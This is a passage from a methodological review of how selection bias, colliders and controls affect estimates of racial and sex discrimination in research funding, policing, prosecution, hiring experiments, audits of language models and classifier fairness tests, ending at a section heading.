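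Controlling for field is easier to defend, since applicants choose their field and panels compare proposals within it, but field isn't neutral either. *Female-dominated disciplines have lower evaluated research quality and funding success rates* analyzes more than 135,000 applicants to government research funds in 2019, mostly in the European Union. Men in the most male-dominated disciplines had a 2-point advantage over their female colleagues and an 11-point advantage over researchers of either sex in the most female-dominated discipline. If a funder decides how much money each field receives, its choices may cause some of the larger gap, and a comparison within fields would miss that part.

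Neither control makes the remaining groups comparable. In Florida, the felony data show how much killings of white people by Black suspects differed from those by white suspects. Among grant applicants, the equivalent difference would be in the quality of their work, which nobody has measured without relying on judgments that could be biased.

In *We found no gender differences in research funding rates*, Traag explains how earlier selection can hide bias in funding. His study covered more than 70,000 applicants to eight funders and found equal success rates for men and women. If universities hold women to a higher standard in hiring, for example, the women who apply for grants should be stronger on average than the men and succeed more often. Equal rates would then point to bias against women in funding, as in the earlier example of two departments with the same admissions table.

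Controlling for past achievement may not reveal the penalty. RoRI, the research institute that published the study, warns that controlling for publications or the prestige of an applicant's university can mask earlier inequality. Traag concludes that the equal rates do not show whether there was bias, and do not justify direct corrections to funding decisions. Since only 36% of the applicants were women, he recommends looking at where differences emerge earlier in academic careers.

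## Police records that contain only people who were stopped

Police records of stops and arrests leave out everyone officers saw but did not stop. Berkson's paradox can therefore hide harsher treatment after the stop, as it did in the earlier example of invented police encounters. Researchers disagree about how badly this distorts the real evidence and when the records alone are enough.

### Force and shootings in Fryer's data

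*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Differences in Police Use of Force* (Fryer, 2019) reported that Black and Hispanic people were more than 50% more likely than white people to experience some form of force when they interacted with police. It found no racial difference in shootings by officers.

Much of the evidence on lesser force comes from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which officers stopped and questioned pedestrians and sometimes searched them for weapons. Officers recorded about five million stops between 2003 and 2013 and noted whether they used their hands, handcuffs, pepper spray or a baton. In the working-paper version, Fryer (2016) adjusts for 125 variables, including the precinct, the circumstances of the stop and the civilian's behaviour. The odds of force remain 18% higher for Black civilians and 12% higher for Hispanic civilians than for white civilians.

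For shootings, he used records from Houston. He compared cases in which officers fired their guns with a random sample of arrests for offences where lethal force is more likely to be justified, such as assaulting an officer or resisting arrest. Black suspects were 27.4% less likely to be shot at than suspects who were neither Black nor Hispanic, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

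Fryer acknowledged that his results are "conditional on an interaction" unless he notes otherwise, and warned that police could treat people equally within interactions even if there are large racial differences in who has them. Black people made up 25.5% of New York City's population but 58% of its recorded stops. He says this looks like a large racial difference if police stop people for no particular reason, but that there is very little evidence of bias if they are trying to prevent violent crime.

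His adjusted figures measure the effect of race only if stopped Black and white civilians with the same recorded characteristics are otherwise comparable. The two groups are not comparable if officers needed less reason to stop the Black civilians.

### Four kinds of encounter

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, analyze encounters, meaning any sighting of a civilian by an officer, whether or not it led to a stop. They define the effect of race as the difference it would make to replace the civilian with someone of another race doing the same thing at the same place and time.

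In their causal graph, race affects both the stop and the use of force, and force can follow only from a stop. An officer's suspicion, which the files don't record, also affects both. As in the invented example, the stop is both a mediator and a collider, here on the path race → stop ← suspicion → force. Knox and colleagues sort encounters by what officers would do with each kind of civilian:

| Kind of encounter | Would officers stop a minority civilian? | Would they stop a white civilian? |
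|---|---|---|
| Always-stop, such as a violent crime in progress | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-minority stop, such as a "furtive movement" | Yes | No |
| Anti-white stop | No | Yes |
| Never-stop | No | No |

Nobody can sort the individual stops of minority civilians into the first two kinds, because that would require knowing what the officer would have done with a white civilian. To make progress, Knox and colleagues assume that:

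- officers use no force without a stop, and record every stop;
- anti-white stops do not occur;
- force is at least as likely in always-stop encounters as in anti-minority stops, for civilians of the same race;
- race is as good as random among encounters with the same recorded characteristics.

Let B be the rate of force among stopped minority civilians, W the rate among stopped white civilians, and ρ (rho) the share of minority stops that are anti-minority stops. If the stopped minority civilians had been white, officers would have let a share ρ of them pass and used no force. They would have stopped the rest and used force at the rate W. The effect of race on the stopped minority civilians is therefore:

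B − (1 − ρ) × W = (B − W) + ρ × W

A naive analysis estimates the effect as B − W, which is too low by ρ × W. The error is zero only if officers make no discriminatory stops or never use force against white civilians. Adding control variables doesn't remove it, even if they make race as good as random among encounters. In the invented example, B and W were both 40% and half of the stops of Black civilians were discriminatory, so the formula gives an effect of 20 percentage points, while the naive estimate is zero.

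The effect on *all* stopped people is harder to pin down. For the stopped white civilians, we need to know how often officers would have used force if they had been members of a minority. That is the minority rate in always-stop encounters, which the files mix with the rate in anti-minority stops. It is at least B by the third assumption, and at most B / (1 − ρ), which it would reach if all the force against minority civilians occurred in always-stop encounters. If v is the share of stops that involve white civilians, the bounds are:

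Lowest value: (B − W) + ρ × W × (1 − v)

Highest value: the lowest value + v × ρ × B / (1 − ρ)

The second formula needs a cap if B / (1 − ρ) exceeds 100%. For the invented encounters, the bounds are 13 and 27 points, and the true effect is 20 points.

### The corrected figures for New York

Stop records contain almost no information about ρ. Any value from zero to just below one could produce the same records, so Knox and colleagues took it from earlier research on New York. From a 2007 study by Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss, they calculated that differences in past arrest rates could not explain 32% of the stops of Black civilians. A 2016 study by Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff found that stops of white civilians turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often than stops of similar Black civilians. If the stops that officers would make regardless of race succeed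 equally often for both groups, the difference must come from additional, less successful stops of Black civilians. Knox and colleagues calculate that ρ would then have to be at least 0.34.

They also coded force differently from Fryer. When he studied force above some level of severity, he dropped every stop in which officers had used a lesser kind. For batons and pepper spray, this removed 21.5% of all stops and 99.8% of all uses of force. Knox and colleagues kept those stops and coded them as not involving the more severe force.

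With the lower value of ρ and a full set of controls, the correction changes the results a great deal:

| Black and Hispanic civilians, 2003–2013 | Naive analysis | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Handcuffings due to race | About 10,000 | About 56,000 |
| Uses of any force due to race | About 75,000 | About 307,000 |
| Share of all uses of force | 10% | 39% |

In the naive analysis of all stops, a civilian's being Black instead of white accounts for 3.9 additional handcuffings per 1,000 stops. The corrected lower bound is 15.5.

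Most of the corrected total depends on the assumed share of discriminatory stops, ρ, since 232,000 of the 307,000 uses of force come from the term ρ × W. Halving ρ would lower the estimated share of uses of force due to race from 39% to about 24%. Knox and colleagues consider their value conservative, because past arrests may themselves reflect discrimination and so make too many stops look justified. But the 32% is based on data from 1998 and 1999, before the period they studied. An unexplained surplus of stops could also include differences in behaviour that arrest rates measure badly, so it is not quite the same as the stops that officers would not have made if the civilians had been white.

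The other assumptions can also fail. Officers might stop a white person in a mostly Black neighbourhood because they suspect a drug purchase, which would be an anti-white stop. Knox and colleagues dropped all stops for suspected drug transactions and got similar results. They could not test whether race was as good as random among encounters, because that requires data on people officers did not stop. That assumption is false if police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and the analyst does not adjust for neighbourhood.

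The *Corrigendum* (February 2026) corrected one table in the article. It reports that a coding error had set ρ to 0.35 for comparisons involving Black civilians, instead of the 0.32 given in the article. The published numbers are valid for 0.35, and using 0.32 changes them slightly without affecting the conclusions. If the lower bound of 15.5 handcuffings came from the same calculation, the formula implies it should be about 14.5. Even if the error had affected every estimate in the article, the share of force due to race would fall only from 39% to about 37%.

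### When arrest records are enough

Knox and colleagues want to estimate the whole effect of race from the moment an officer sees someone. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020, revised until 2022), Gaebler, Cai and colleagues ask a narrower question, which researchers can sometimes answer with filtered records. Suppose an officer arrests someone and writes a report. A prosecutor then decides whether to press charges, seeing only the report and the person's criminal record. The officer perceives the person's race before the arrest, but the prosecutor perceives it afterwards, so someone could in principle change the race stated in the report without changing anything about the arrest.

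The *second-stage effect* is the difference this change would make to the charging rate among people already arrested. Let M be 1 for an arrest, and let Ŷ(b) and Ŷ(w) be the decisions the prosecutor would make after perceiving the person as Black or as white:

Second-stage effect = P(Ŷ(b) = 1 | M = 1) − P(Ŷ(w) = 1 | M = 1)

An analyst can compute the effect of perceived race on prosecutors' decisions about arrested people by applying the adjustment formula to arrest records alone, if two conditions hold. First, among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, the race the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide if they perceived the person as Black or as white. Gaebler and colleagues call this condition *subset ignorability*. Second, each group of arrested people with the same recorded characteristics must include both Black and white people.

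Discriminatory arrests don't bias the estimate of the prosecutor's discrimination here, because the prosecutor never sees the behaviour that led to them. Behaviour affects the charge only through the report, so holding the report fixed blocks the path race → arrest ← behaviour → report → charge. Gaebler and colleagues checked this with simulated officers who discriminated in both their arrests and their reports. Estimates of the prosecutor's discrimination were accurate when the analyst had the reports and the criminal records, but too low without the reports.

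They then studied felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. Of 25,918 cases, 14,686 involved Black people and 11,232 involved non-Hispanic white people. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black group and 50% of the white group. After adjusting for criminal history, alleged offence, location and other details, the estimated effect of being Black was −0.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +0.2.

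The files lacked some information that prosecutors see, such as forensic evidence, so subset ignorability probably did not hold exactly. A missing factor as influential as criminal history would not have changed the estimate's sign, but one as influential as the alleged offence could have. In an extreme case, where the missing factor was as influential as all the recorded factors combined, excluding the alleged offence, the effect could exceed 13 points. Gaebler and colleagues still think race had a limited effect on these decisions.

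Even a correct estimate of this kind leaves out any discrimination in the officers' reports. Gaebler and colleagues also note that prosecutors charged people of different races with drug possession at nearly equal rates, but 62% of the 748 people charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's residents.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) answered early drafts of this argument in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*. They apply subset ignorability to the use of force after a stop, assuming for the sake of argument that race is random among encounters. Suppose officers stop minority civilians for assault or jaywalking, but white civilians only for assault. Subset ignorability then requires officers to be as ready to use force against a jaywalker as against someone committing an assault.

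If anti-white stops also exist, the condition can hold, but only if the numbers balance exactly. In one example from Knox and colleagues, a third of minority stops are for assault and the rest are for jaywalking, while two thirds of white stops are for assault and the rest are anti-white. Officers would use force against minority civilians in every assault encounter and in half of the encounters that lead to anti-white stops. For the condition to hold, they must also use force against minority civilians in exactly 75% of jaywalking encounters. When encounters with the two groups also differ before any stop, Knox and colleagues prove that the bias from those differences must exactly cancel the selection bias. They consider this too unlikely to assume, since it would violate faithfulness.

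Their objection is strong for the use of force, because the same officer decides whether to stop someone and whether to use force, and suspicion influences both decisions without appearing in the file. It is much weaker against the charging study. A prosecutor who works only from a file cannot react to anything outside it, so if the analyst has the whole file, the balance follows from how the decision is made and doesn't depend on coincidence. The two sides also disagree less than they did. According to Knox and colleagues, Gaebler and colleagues claimed in an early draft that their formal results held whether there were two decision-makers or one. In the 2022 version, Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination in officers' use of force is challenging to measure, because it is hard to imagine changing someone's perceived race after the officer has begun to decide.

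### The people whom officers let pass

Effects among stopped people can be misleading even if an analyst estimates them perfectly. In *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021) prove that race can make both stops and force more likely for minority civilians even when its average effect among stopped people is to make force less likely.

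In an invented example, police encounter 1,000 Black and 9,000 white civilians. In 20% of encounters with each group, officers would stop the civilian only if the civilian were Black. In another 10%, they would do so only if the civilian were white, and in the rest they would stop nobody. They use force in 50% of their stops of Black civilians and 40% of their stops of white civilians. The records then contain 200 Black civilians, 100 of whom experienced force, and 900 white civilians, 360 of whom did. Force occurs in 10% of all encounters with Black civilians and 4% of those with white civilians. But if all 1,100 stopped people had been Black, officers would not have stopped the 900 white civilians and would have used force 100 times. If all had been white, officers would not have stopped the 200 Black civilians and would have used force 360 times. Among stopped people, being Black therefore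 appears to protect against force. This reversal depends on officers stopping some people only because they are white, which Knox and colleagues assume does not happen.

Zhao and colleagues prefer to compare the risk of force per encounter, as a ratio:

Risk ratio = (B / W) × (odds that a stop involves a Black civilian) / (odds that an encounter does)

An analyst needs to know only the racial mix of encounters, not how many took place. The formula also works without the assumptions about anti-white stops and the severity of encounters. In the New York data, the naive ratio B / W is 1.29. Estimating the racial mix of encounters from census survey data for the metropolitan area gives a risk ratio of 13.6, and estimating it from a national survey of contacts between police and the public gives 32.3.

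These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier correction. If ρ is 0.32, officers stop Black civilians about 1.5 times as often per encounter as white civilians, and the risk ratio is 1.9. A ratio of 13.6 would mean, under the assumptions of Knox and colleagues, that about 90% of the stops of Black New Yorkers were discriminatory. The estimates differ because they use different benchmarks. Past arrests partly account for differences in crime and policing between groups, whereas using the population survey means assuming that officers encounter each group in proportion to its size. If more officers patrol Black neighbourhoods, they probably encounter Black residents more often than their share of the population implies. Doubling the odds that an encounter involves a Black civilian would halve the ratio to 6.8.

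Zhao and colleagues call their outside data crude approximations. They also computed ratios by precinct, which adjusts for location but not for what civilians were doing. The adjusted ratios were higher than the naive ones in all but three precincts, and exceeded 30 in several. The naive ratio is a lower bound if officers stop minority civilians more readily on average. The evidence that selection hides some of the disparity is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much it hides.

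Data on everyone officers encounter, including people they don't stop, would solve part of this problem. Knox and colleagues propose using highway cameras to photograph passing cars, then linking the licence plates to records of stops. Analysts could then see roughly what officers saw, such as the driver, the car and its speed, even for cars that officers ignored. They could use this to estimate the total effect of race on outcomes such as searches and tickets. The method would miss any bias in where police set up patrols, and shootings are too rare to study this way. Other researchers study encounters that officers have little choice about, such as traffic accidents, or compare stops made in daylight with stops made after dark, when officers may not be able to see a driver's race.

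### Comparing officers in Chicago and Seattle

*Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Gonçalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) estimates the missing racial mix from differences between officers. It studies force during arrests, using 134,361 arrests and about 2.2 million shifts worked by nearly 5,000 officers in Chicago (2012–2015) and Seattle (2019–2022). The shift records are essential because they include shifts when an officer arrested nobody.

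The first step is to calculate how many arrests each officer makes per shift, adjusted for place and time. The second is to look at the racial mix of the people arrested by the officers who make the most arrests. If officers on the same assignment encounter the same potential arrests, and some officer would make every arrest that any colleague would make, then that officer's arrests are representative of everyone whom at least one officer would arrest.

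Black people made up 56% of those arrested, but only about 49% of the potential arrests. The Black share of those arrested fell steadily as officers' arrest rates rose, at a similar rate in both cities. The estimates imply that Black people at risk of arrest were about 30% more likely to be arrested than others at risk.

To correct the disparity in force, let π be the Black share of potential arrests and πs the Black share of actual arrests:

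Corrected disparity = (B − W) + [1 − (π / (1 − π)) × ((1 − πs) / πs)] × W

Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black people, and the recorded gap was 0.55 percentage points. The bracket equals 0.24, so the corrected disparity is 0.55 + 0.24 × 2.3 = 1.1 points, twice the recorded one. The correction has the same form as the one for New York, with 0.24 in place of ρ. Gonçalves and colleagues estimate the 0.24 from the arrests, whereas Knox and colleagues had to take ρ from other studies. The two values concern different cities and different decisions, so they need not agree.

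The result depends on extrapolating to the most active officers. The corrected disparity ranges from about 0.8 to 1.6 points, depending on which officers count as most active and how much measurement error is allowed for, but it is always larger than the recorded gap. The assumptions also limit how far the racial mix of any officer's arrests can differ from that of the most active officer. The data did not violate these limits by more than chance could explain, although this doesn't prove the assumptions true.

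Even a corrected disparity does not measure discrimination, because the two groups may differ in other ways. When Gonçalves and colleagues compared people of the same sex, broad age group and type of offence, about 70% of the disparity remained, which they think suggests an important role for discrimination by officers. However, they did not hold fixed resistance during the arrest, for example.

Their method cannot detect a bias that all officers share. If every officer ignored a certain offence when white people committed it, the method would not count those people as potential arrests. The method also leaves out force used without an arrest, which accounts for 38% of recorded force incidents in Chicago and 20% in Seattle. The corrected disparity would be 2.2 points if the benchmark were the cities' residents instead, but residents are not all equally likely to do something that leads to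 an arrest.

Ba, Knox and colleagues also compared Chicago officers on similar patrols, but by the officers' own race and sex. Black and Hispanic officers made far fewer stops and arrests than white officers and used force less often, especially against Black civilians. Most of the difference came from less enforcement of low-level offences. Because the comparison covers everything officers did on their patrols, selective stops do not distort it. Who enters police records therefore depends partly on which officer is working. But the comparison has no neutral officer as a standard, so it doesn't measure how much any group of officers discriminates.

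### The shootings in Houston again

Gonçalves and colleagues also applied their correction to Fryer's results, assuming that selection was proportionally as strong in his data. The correction increased the disparities in lesser force. For the Houston shootings, it shrank the apparent advantage of Black suspects without turning it into a clear disadvantage. Only one of the six corrected estimates was positive, and it was close to zero.

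Fryer's adjusted estimate put the risk for Black suspects about 27% below that of the comparison group. The correction adds back about 24% of the comparison group's risk, which leaves almost no gap. With the value of 0.32 from the New York stops, Black suspects' risk would be about 5% higher than the comparison group's. Neither correction value comes from Houston, and Fryer's original estimate was imprecise.

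Selection may also have worked differently in Fryer's sample of arrests. The sample included arrests for offences such as attempted murder of an officer, where officers have little choice about making an arrest, and for resisting or interfering with an arrest, where they may have a good deal of choice. If officers used the lesser charges more readily against Black suspects, the extra arrests would make shootings of Black suspects look rarer than they were in comparable situations, just as the minor stops made force look rarer in the invented example.

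## Experiments that assign race or sex, and simulated audits

Researchers who have only police records must estimate how many people officers let pass. In an experiment, researchers know the equivalent number because they create the cases. In a *correspondence experiment*, they send employers fictitious job applications and randomly assign each one a name that suggests a particular race or sex.

Random assignment removes confounding because only chance determines which application gets which name. Applications with white names are no stronger on average than the others, so apart from chance, the difference in response rates equals the effect of the names. Employers' decisions also can't affect which applications are in the data, because the researchers choose the job advertisements before any employer responds and record every application, including those that get no answer.

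### Fictitious applications to large employers

Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 84,000 applications to 108 large companies for *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (2021). They aimed to sample 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and to send each job four pairs of applications. Each pair had one applicant with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name. They also randomized the applicants' sex, age, education and work history.

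Within 30 days, employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. The 2.1-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, and its size varied between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include about one.

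The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, and the experiment rules out an average gap much larger than 0.6 points. But the gaps at individual companies had a standard deviation of 2.7 points, because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Random assignment doesn't stop opposite biases from cancelling in an average, as they did in Bickel and colleagues' two hypothetical departments.

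*Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from 2016 and 2017 in which researchers sent four applications from fictitious new graduates to each of 9,220 job advertisements. Employers called back Black men less often than white men, by 5.1 percentage points in management jobs and 1.7 points in office and administrative jobs. Applicants' career choices cannot explain either gap, because the researchers decided who applied to each job. But the researchers did not randomly assign the type of job, so the *difference* between the two gaps is an observational finding, and management jobs may differ from office jobs in many ways.

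### Audits of language models

The same design can also test software. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to each candidate. The study used 6,006 real job postings and four pairs of invented candidates for each posting, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair differed only in name.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, returned "yes" for white names 2.12 points more often than for Black names. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favoured white names and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage explain the reversal. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence of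 the earlier bias comes from a single model.

An auditor can show a model the same application twice, once with each name, and observe both decisions that a counterfactual definition compares. This wouldn't work with an employer, who would notice two identical applications. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,396 pairs, accepting only the white candidate in 953 and only the Black candidate in 443. The gap of 2.12 points is the difference between those two counts as a share of all pairs. Each of the later models, including the four with no significant gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs (2.3%). A name can therefore change individual decisions even when its average effect is close to zero.

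Some of those changes may be noise. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, point out that the setting meant to make a model's output repeatable doesn't guarantee it. They made 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage, and the models rated applicants, made yes/no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction. In yes/no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points.

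The order of the candidates affected the rankings at least as much as any demographic trait. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places. In standardized terms, this was about twice the largest effect of race, though chance could explain the difference. The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in the name, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. An audit with obviously matched candidates may therefore reveal little about how a model ranks real ones, so Vohra and Ravikiran based their ranking results on lists of applications that varied in quality.

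They also nearly raised the kind of false alarm that Simpson's paradox produces. In a follow-up that reworded the instructions for a subset of the applications, applicants with Black names appeared to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The full experiment was balanced, but in this subset the Black names happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 points with the original wording, against 3.39 for the others. When the researchers compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

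VoxDev's *AI in hiring* summarizes a 2025 experiment that found a different pattern. The experiment tested five older models on about 361,000 invented résumés, and the models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage. A single average for each race, combining men and women, could hide that disadvantage.

### What these experiments leave out

Most of these experiments measure only whether employers contact the fictitious applicants, so they don't cover interviews, job offers or pay negotiations. Braun and colleagues cite a study in which an early gap in callbacks left Black applicants with less experience and so contributed to later gaps.

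Following only the applicants who succeed at the first stage would reintroduce selection bias, because those who get callbacks may no longer be comparable across groups.

An experiment also measures the response to a particular signal. Rahmattalabi and Xiang note that changing an applicant's postcode instead of their name would have given a different result. *Hiring bias against transgender women depends on both identity and appearance* (Dolan, 2026) reports a German field experiment with more than 10,000 applications. Transgender women received about 10% fewer positive responses if they disclosed their identity, or if their photograph showed features that people associate with men. With both signals, they received 32% fewer, well above the 19% that would result if each signal independently cut responses by 10%. An experiment that used only one signal would have found less than a third of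 the combined reduction.

For language models, names may be a weak signal. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and evidence that a résumé's wording can reveal demographic identity even without the identifying details. Names can also suggest social class. Kline and colleagues compared first names within each combination of race and sex and found no significant differences in contact rates. That makes class a less likely explanation, at least for the employers and names they studied.

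Researchers invent the applicants in these experiments, so the results cannot show who would have applied or how real applicants got their qualifications. Duke Power would have passed a test with matched applications from Black and white workers, because its diploma rule had an unequal effect only among real workers.

Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe a trade-off in which studying a later decision makes the two groups easier to compare but leaves more of the earlier discrimination out of the audit.

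### The suburb example

In a *situation test*, researchers send matched pairs of people to apply for the same job. In *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2020) describe a simulated version in which an auditor enters a person's record into a prediction model, changes only the protected attribute and checks whether the prediction changes. They call this the naive situation test and argue that it can miss discrimination.

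In their example, a company predicts its employees' salaries from race, education and suburb. Six highly educated employees receive these predictions:

| Predicted to earn more than $50,000 | White employees | Black employees |
|---|---|---|
| Suburb A | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Suburb B | 0 of 1 | 0 of 2 |
| All | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Changing an employee's race while keeping education and suburb the same never changes the prediction, so the model passes the naive test. Yet it predicts a high salary for two thirds of the white employees and only one third of the equally educated Black employees. Xu and colleagues attribute the test's failure to detect this disparity to collider bias. In their causal graph, race and salary both affect which suburb a person lives in, so holding suburb fixed creates a false association between race and salary that cancels the real one.

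Their main theorem identifies which variables to hold fixed. Let Y be the recorded salary (1 if it is above $50,000), X all the variables other than race and salary, and B the direct causes of salary other than race. If the graph includes every common cause:

P(Y = 1 | do(A = a), do(X = x)) = P(Y = 1 | A = a, B = b)

The left side is the rate that would result if someone set race and every other variable, and the right side is a rate in recorded data. The proof has three steps. First, setting variables that salary affects doesn't change salary, so they drop out. Second, once the direct causes have fixed values, the remaining variables make no difference. Third, when nothing hidden affects both salary and one of its direct causes, observing the causes gives the same rate as setting them. An auditor can therefore measure the controlled direct effect of race by comparing people with the same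 values of B. Including indirect causes of salary in B doesn't distort the measurement, but including effects of salary can.

The theorem is correct, but it applies to the recorded salary, while the naive test examines the model's *prediction*. Suburb is a mediator for the prediction because the model takes it as an input (race → suburb → predicted salary). An auditor who types "suburb A" into the model is also setting an input rather than selecting people who live there, so this cannot create a false association. The naive test correctly finds that race has no direct effect on the prediction, because the whole gap passes through suburb.

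That gap may still be discriminatory, because suburb could be a proxy for race. Kilbertus and colleagues' definition of proxy discrimination covers this case without calling suburb a collider. Xu and colleagues say that variables affected by a protected attribute can be proxies for it, and they count them as protected. By their rule, an auditor should change suburb along with race.

The collider label is easier to defend if the auditor wants to know whether the company's *past salaries* were discriminatory. The auditor is then using the model as a summary of salary records that the company keeps private. Suppose the company underpaid Black employees, and well-paid employees moved to suburb A. A model trained on those records would learn how often people of each race, education and suburb had high salaries. Comparing its predictions for people in the same suburb would understate the effect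 of race on pay, because the recorded salaries had helped to determine where people lived.

The method that Xu and colleagues propose is meant to remove this bias without access to those records. They call it the unbiased situation test. The auditor changes race, holds the causes of salary fixed and averages the model's predictions over the remaining variables C, such as suburb:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, B = b) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, B = b, C = c) × P(C = c)

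The weights P(C = c) come from a source such as a census, but they are the same for both races, so the formula is wrong whenever the races live in different suburbs. In the example, half of the employees live in suburb A, so the formula gives 50% for both white and Black employees. The new test therefore misses the same gap as the naive one. Recovering the true rates of two thirds and one third requires weighting the suburbs by where people of each race and education level live. If both races get the same weights, any model that doesn't use race directly will pass.

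The method did better in experiments. Xu and colleagues took 46,447 records from the *Adult* income data and gave each person an invented suburb that depended on race and recorded salary. They trained four kinds of model and tested 1% of the records. To decide which people had truly suffered discrimination, they compared recorded salaries across races for people with the same causes of salary:

| Model | Discriminated cases found: naive test | Discriminated cases found: new test | Flagged cases that were correct: naive test | Flagged cases that were correct: new test |
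|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 56.3% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 98.8% |
| Support vector machine | 74.1% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 81.0% |
| Random forest | 57.7% | 65.2% | 86.9% | 98.4% |
| Neural network | 67.9% | 69.2% | 82.8% | 97.2% |

The new test produced fewer false alarms and detected more of the cases of discrimination with every model, though it detected only slightly more with the neural network. The correct answers came from past salaries and not from the models' predictions, so this is evidence that the test helps detect unfairness in those salaries.

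That choice causes trouble when Xu and colleagues use the test to rank the models by fairness. The test misses about 35% of the discriminated cases with the random forest. When they compare tests, they count these misses as the test's errors, but when they rank models, they count the same kind of case as one that the model has "corrected", which is partly why the random forest ranks as the fairest. An auditor would need a separate standard for the predictions to know which interpretation was right.

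### Whether race and sex can be treatments

All these experiments change a signal of race or sex and keep everything else the same. Some legal scholars and philosophers object that race and sex cannot be separated from everything else in this way. Their objection is conceptual, and differs from the practical one that nobody can change a person's race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates an action. In her view, identifying discrimination therefore requires more than showing that race made a difference. It also requires an account of what makes up a racial category in a given society, and a moral theory of how to treat people fairly given what those categories are.

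Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply a similar argument to causal graphs. A typical graph has an arrow from sex to, say, choice of department. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex *is* as a social status. If so, the arrow is a mistake, and it makes little sense to ask what would happen if sex changed while its social meaning stayed the same.

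One reply is to define the treatment as the decision-maker's *perception* of race, as in the study of prosecutors' charging decisions. James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a version of this in 2011, and Rahmattalabi and Xiang build on it. An experimenter can change the perception by changing the applicant's name, and everything earlier in the applicant's life counts as background.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that perceiving race changes how people perceive other things. They imagine a woman muttering and waving a stick in a society that believes in witches. Observers who take her for a witch see her casting a spell with a wand, whereas others watching the same behaviour see her talking to herself and moving a branch. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite a psychological finding that people are more likely to regard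 a push as violent when the person pushing is Black.

This creates a dilemma for studies that control for criminal record or social class. Such a study might assume that people who perceive someone's race form no beliefs about that person's record or class, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider implausible. Otherwise, the controls remove part of the effect of perceived race, and the choice to remove it must rest on a moral view about which applicants or defendants deserve equal treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not reject empirical tests of discrimination, but they want researchers to state and defend that view.

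The objection is stronger against analyses of records with many control variables than against experiments with names. When an employer infers something about class or criminality from a name, the measured effect includes the consequences of that inference. Finding that Black names reduced contacts by 2.1 points requires no theory of race, but calling the whole reduction racial discrimination does. In this case the law gives an answer, since Kline and colleagues note that US employers may not treat applicants differently by race, whatever their motive.

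Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal tests on the grounds that the experimenter changes *signals* of race. He concedes much of the critics' point by accepting that whether something counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and moral question. But he argues that once this question is settled, a counterfactual test can show whether the signal affected the decision.

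Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, think that such replies give up too much, because they replace race with something else as the cause. Their analogy is a bird trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, we can correctly say that it did so because the object was crimson or, in less detail, because it was red. Redness is still a cause, even though nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade.

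In their model, race is likewise a high-level variable made up of lower-level features and social relations. An *alignment* maps low-level values to races. The two levels are *causally consistent* if changing the low-level features and then translating the result gives the same answer as changing race directly. Changing race always changes some of its components, but on this account that doesn't prevent causal analysis.

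One change of race can still correspond to many different low-level changes. If these have different effects on a decision, there is no single effect of race. A looser version of the model requires only that nearly all of them have similar effects. The first names in the experiment by Kline and colleagues come close to meeting this requirement, since the choice of name within each race made little difference. The two signals in the German experiment do not meet it when combined, because together they had about three times the effect of either alone.

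Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an alignment still requires moral judgment. Every résumé that Braun and colleagues sent listed one of twelve flagship public universities, so their experiment could not detect a penalty against graduates of historically Black universities. The experiment left out a form of racial discrimination if having attended such a university is part of what employers treat as race, but the researchers were right to keep it out of the comparison if it is a separate qualification.

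## What courts and regulators measure

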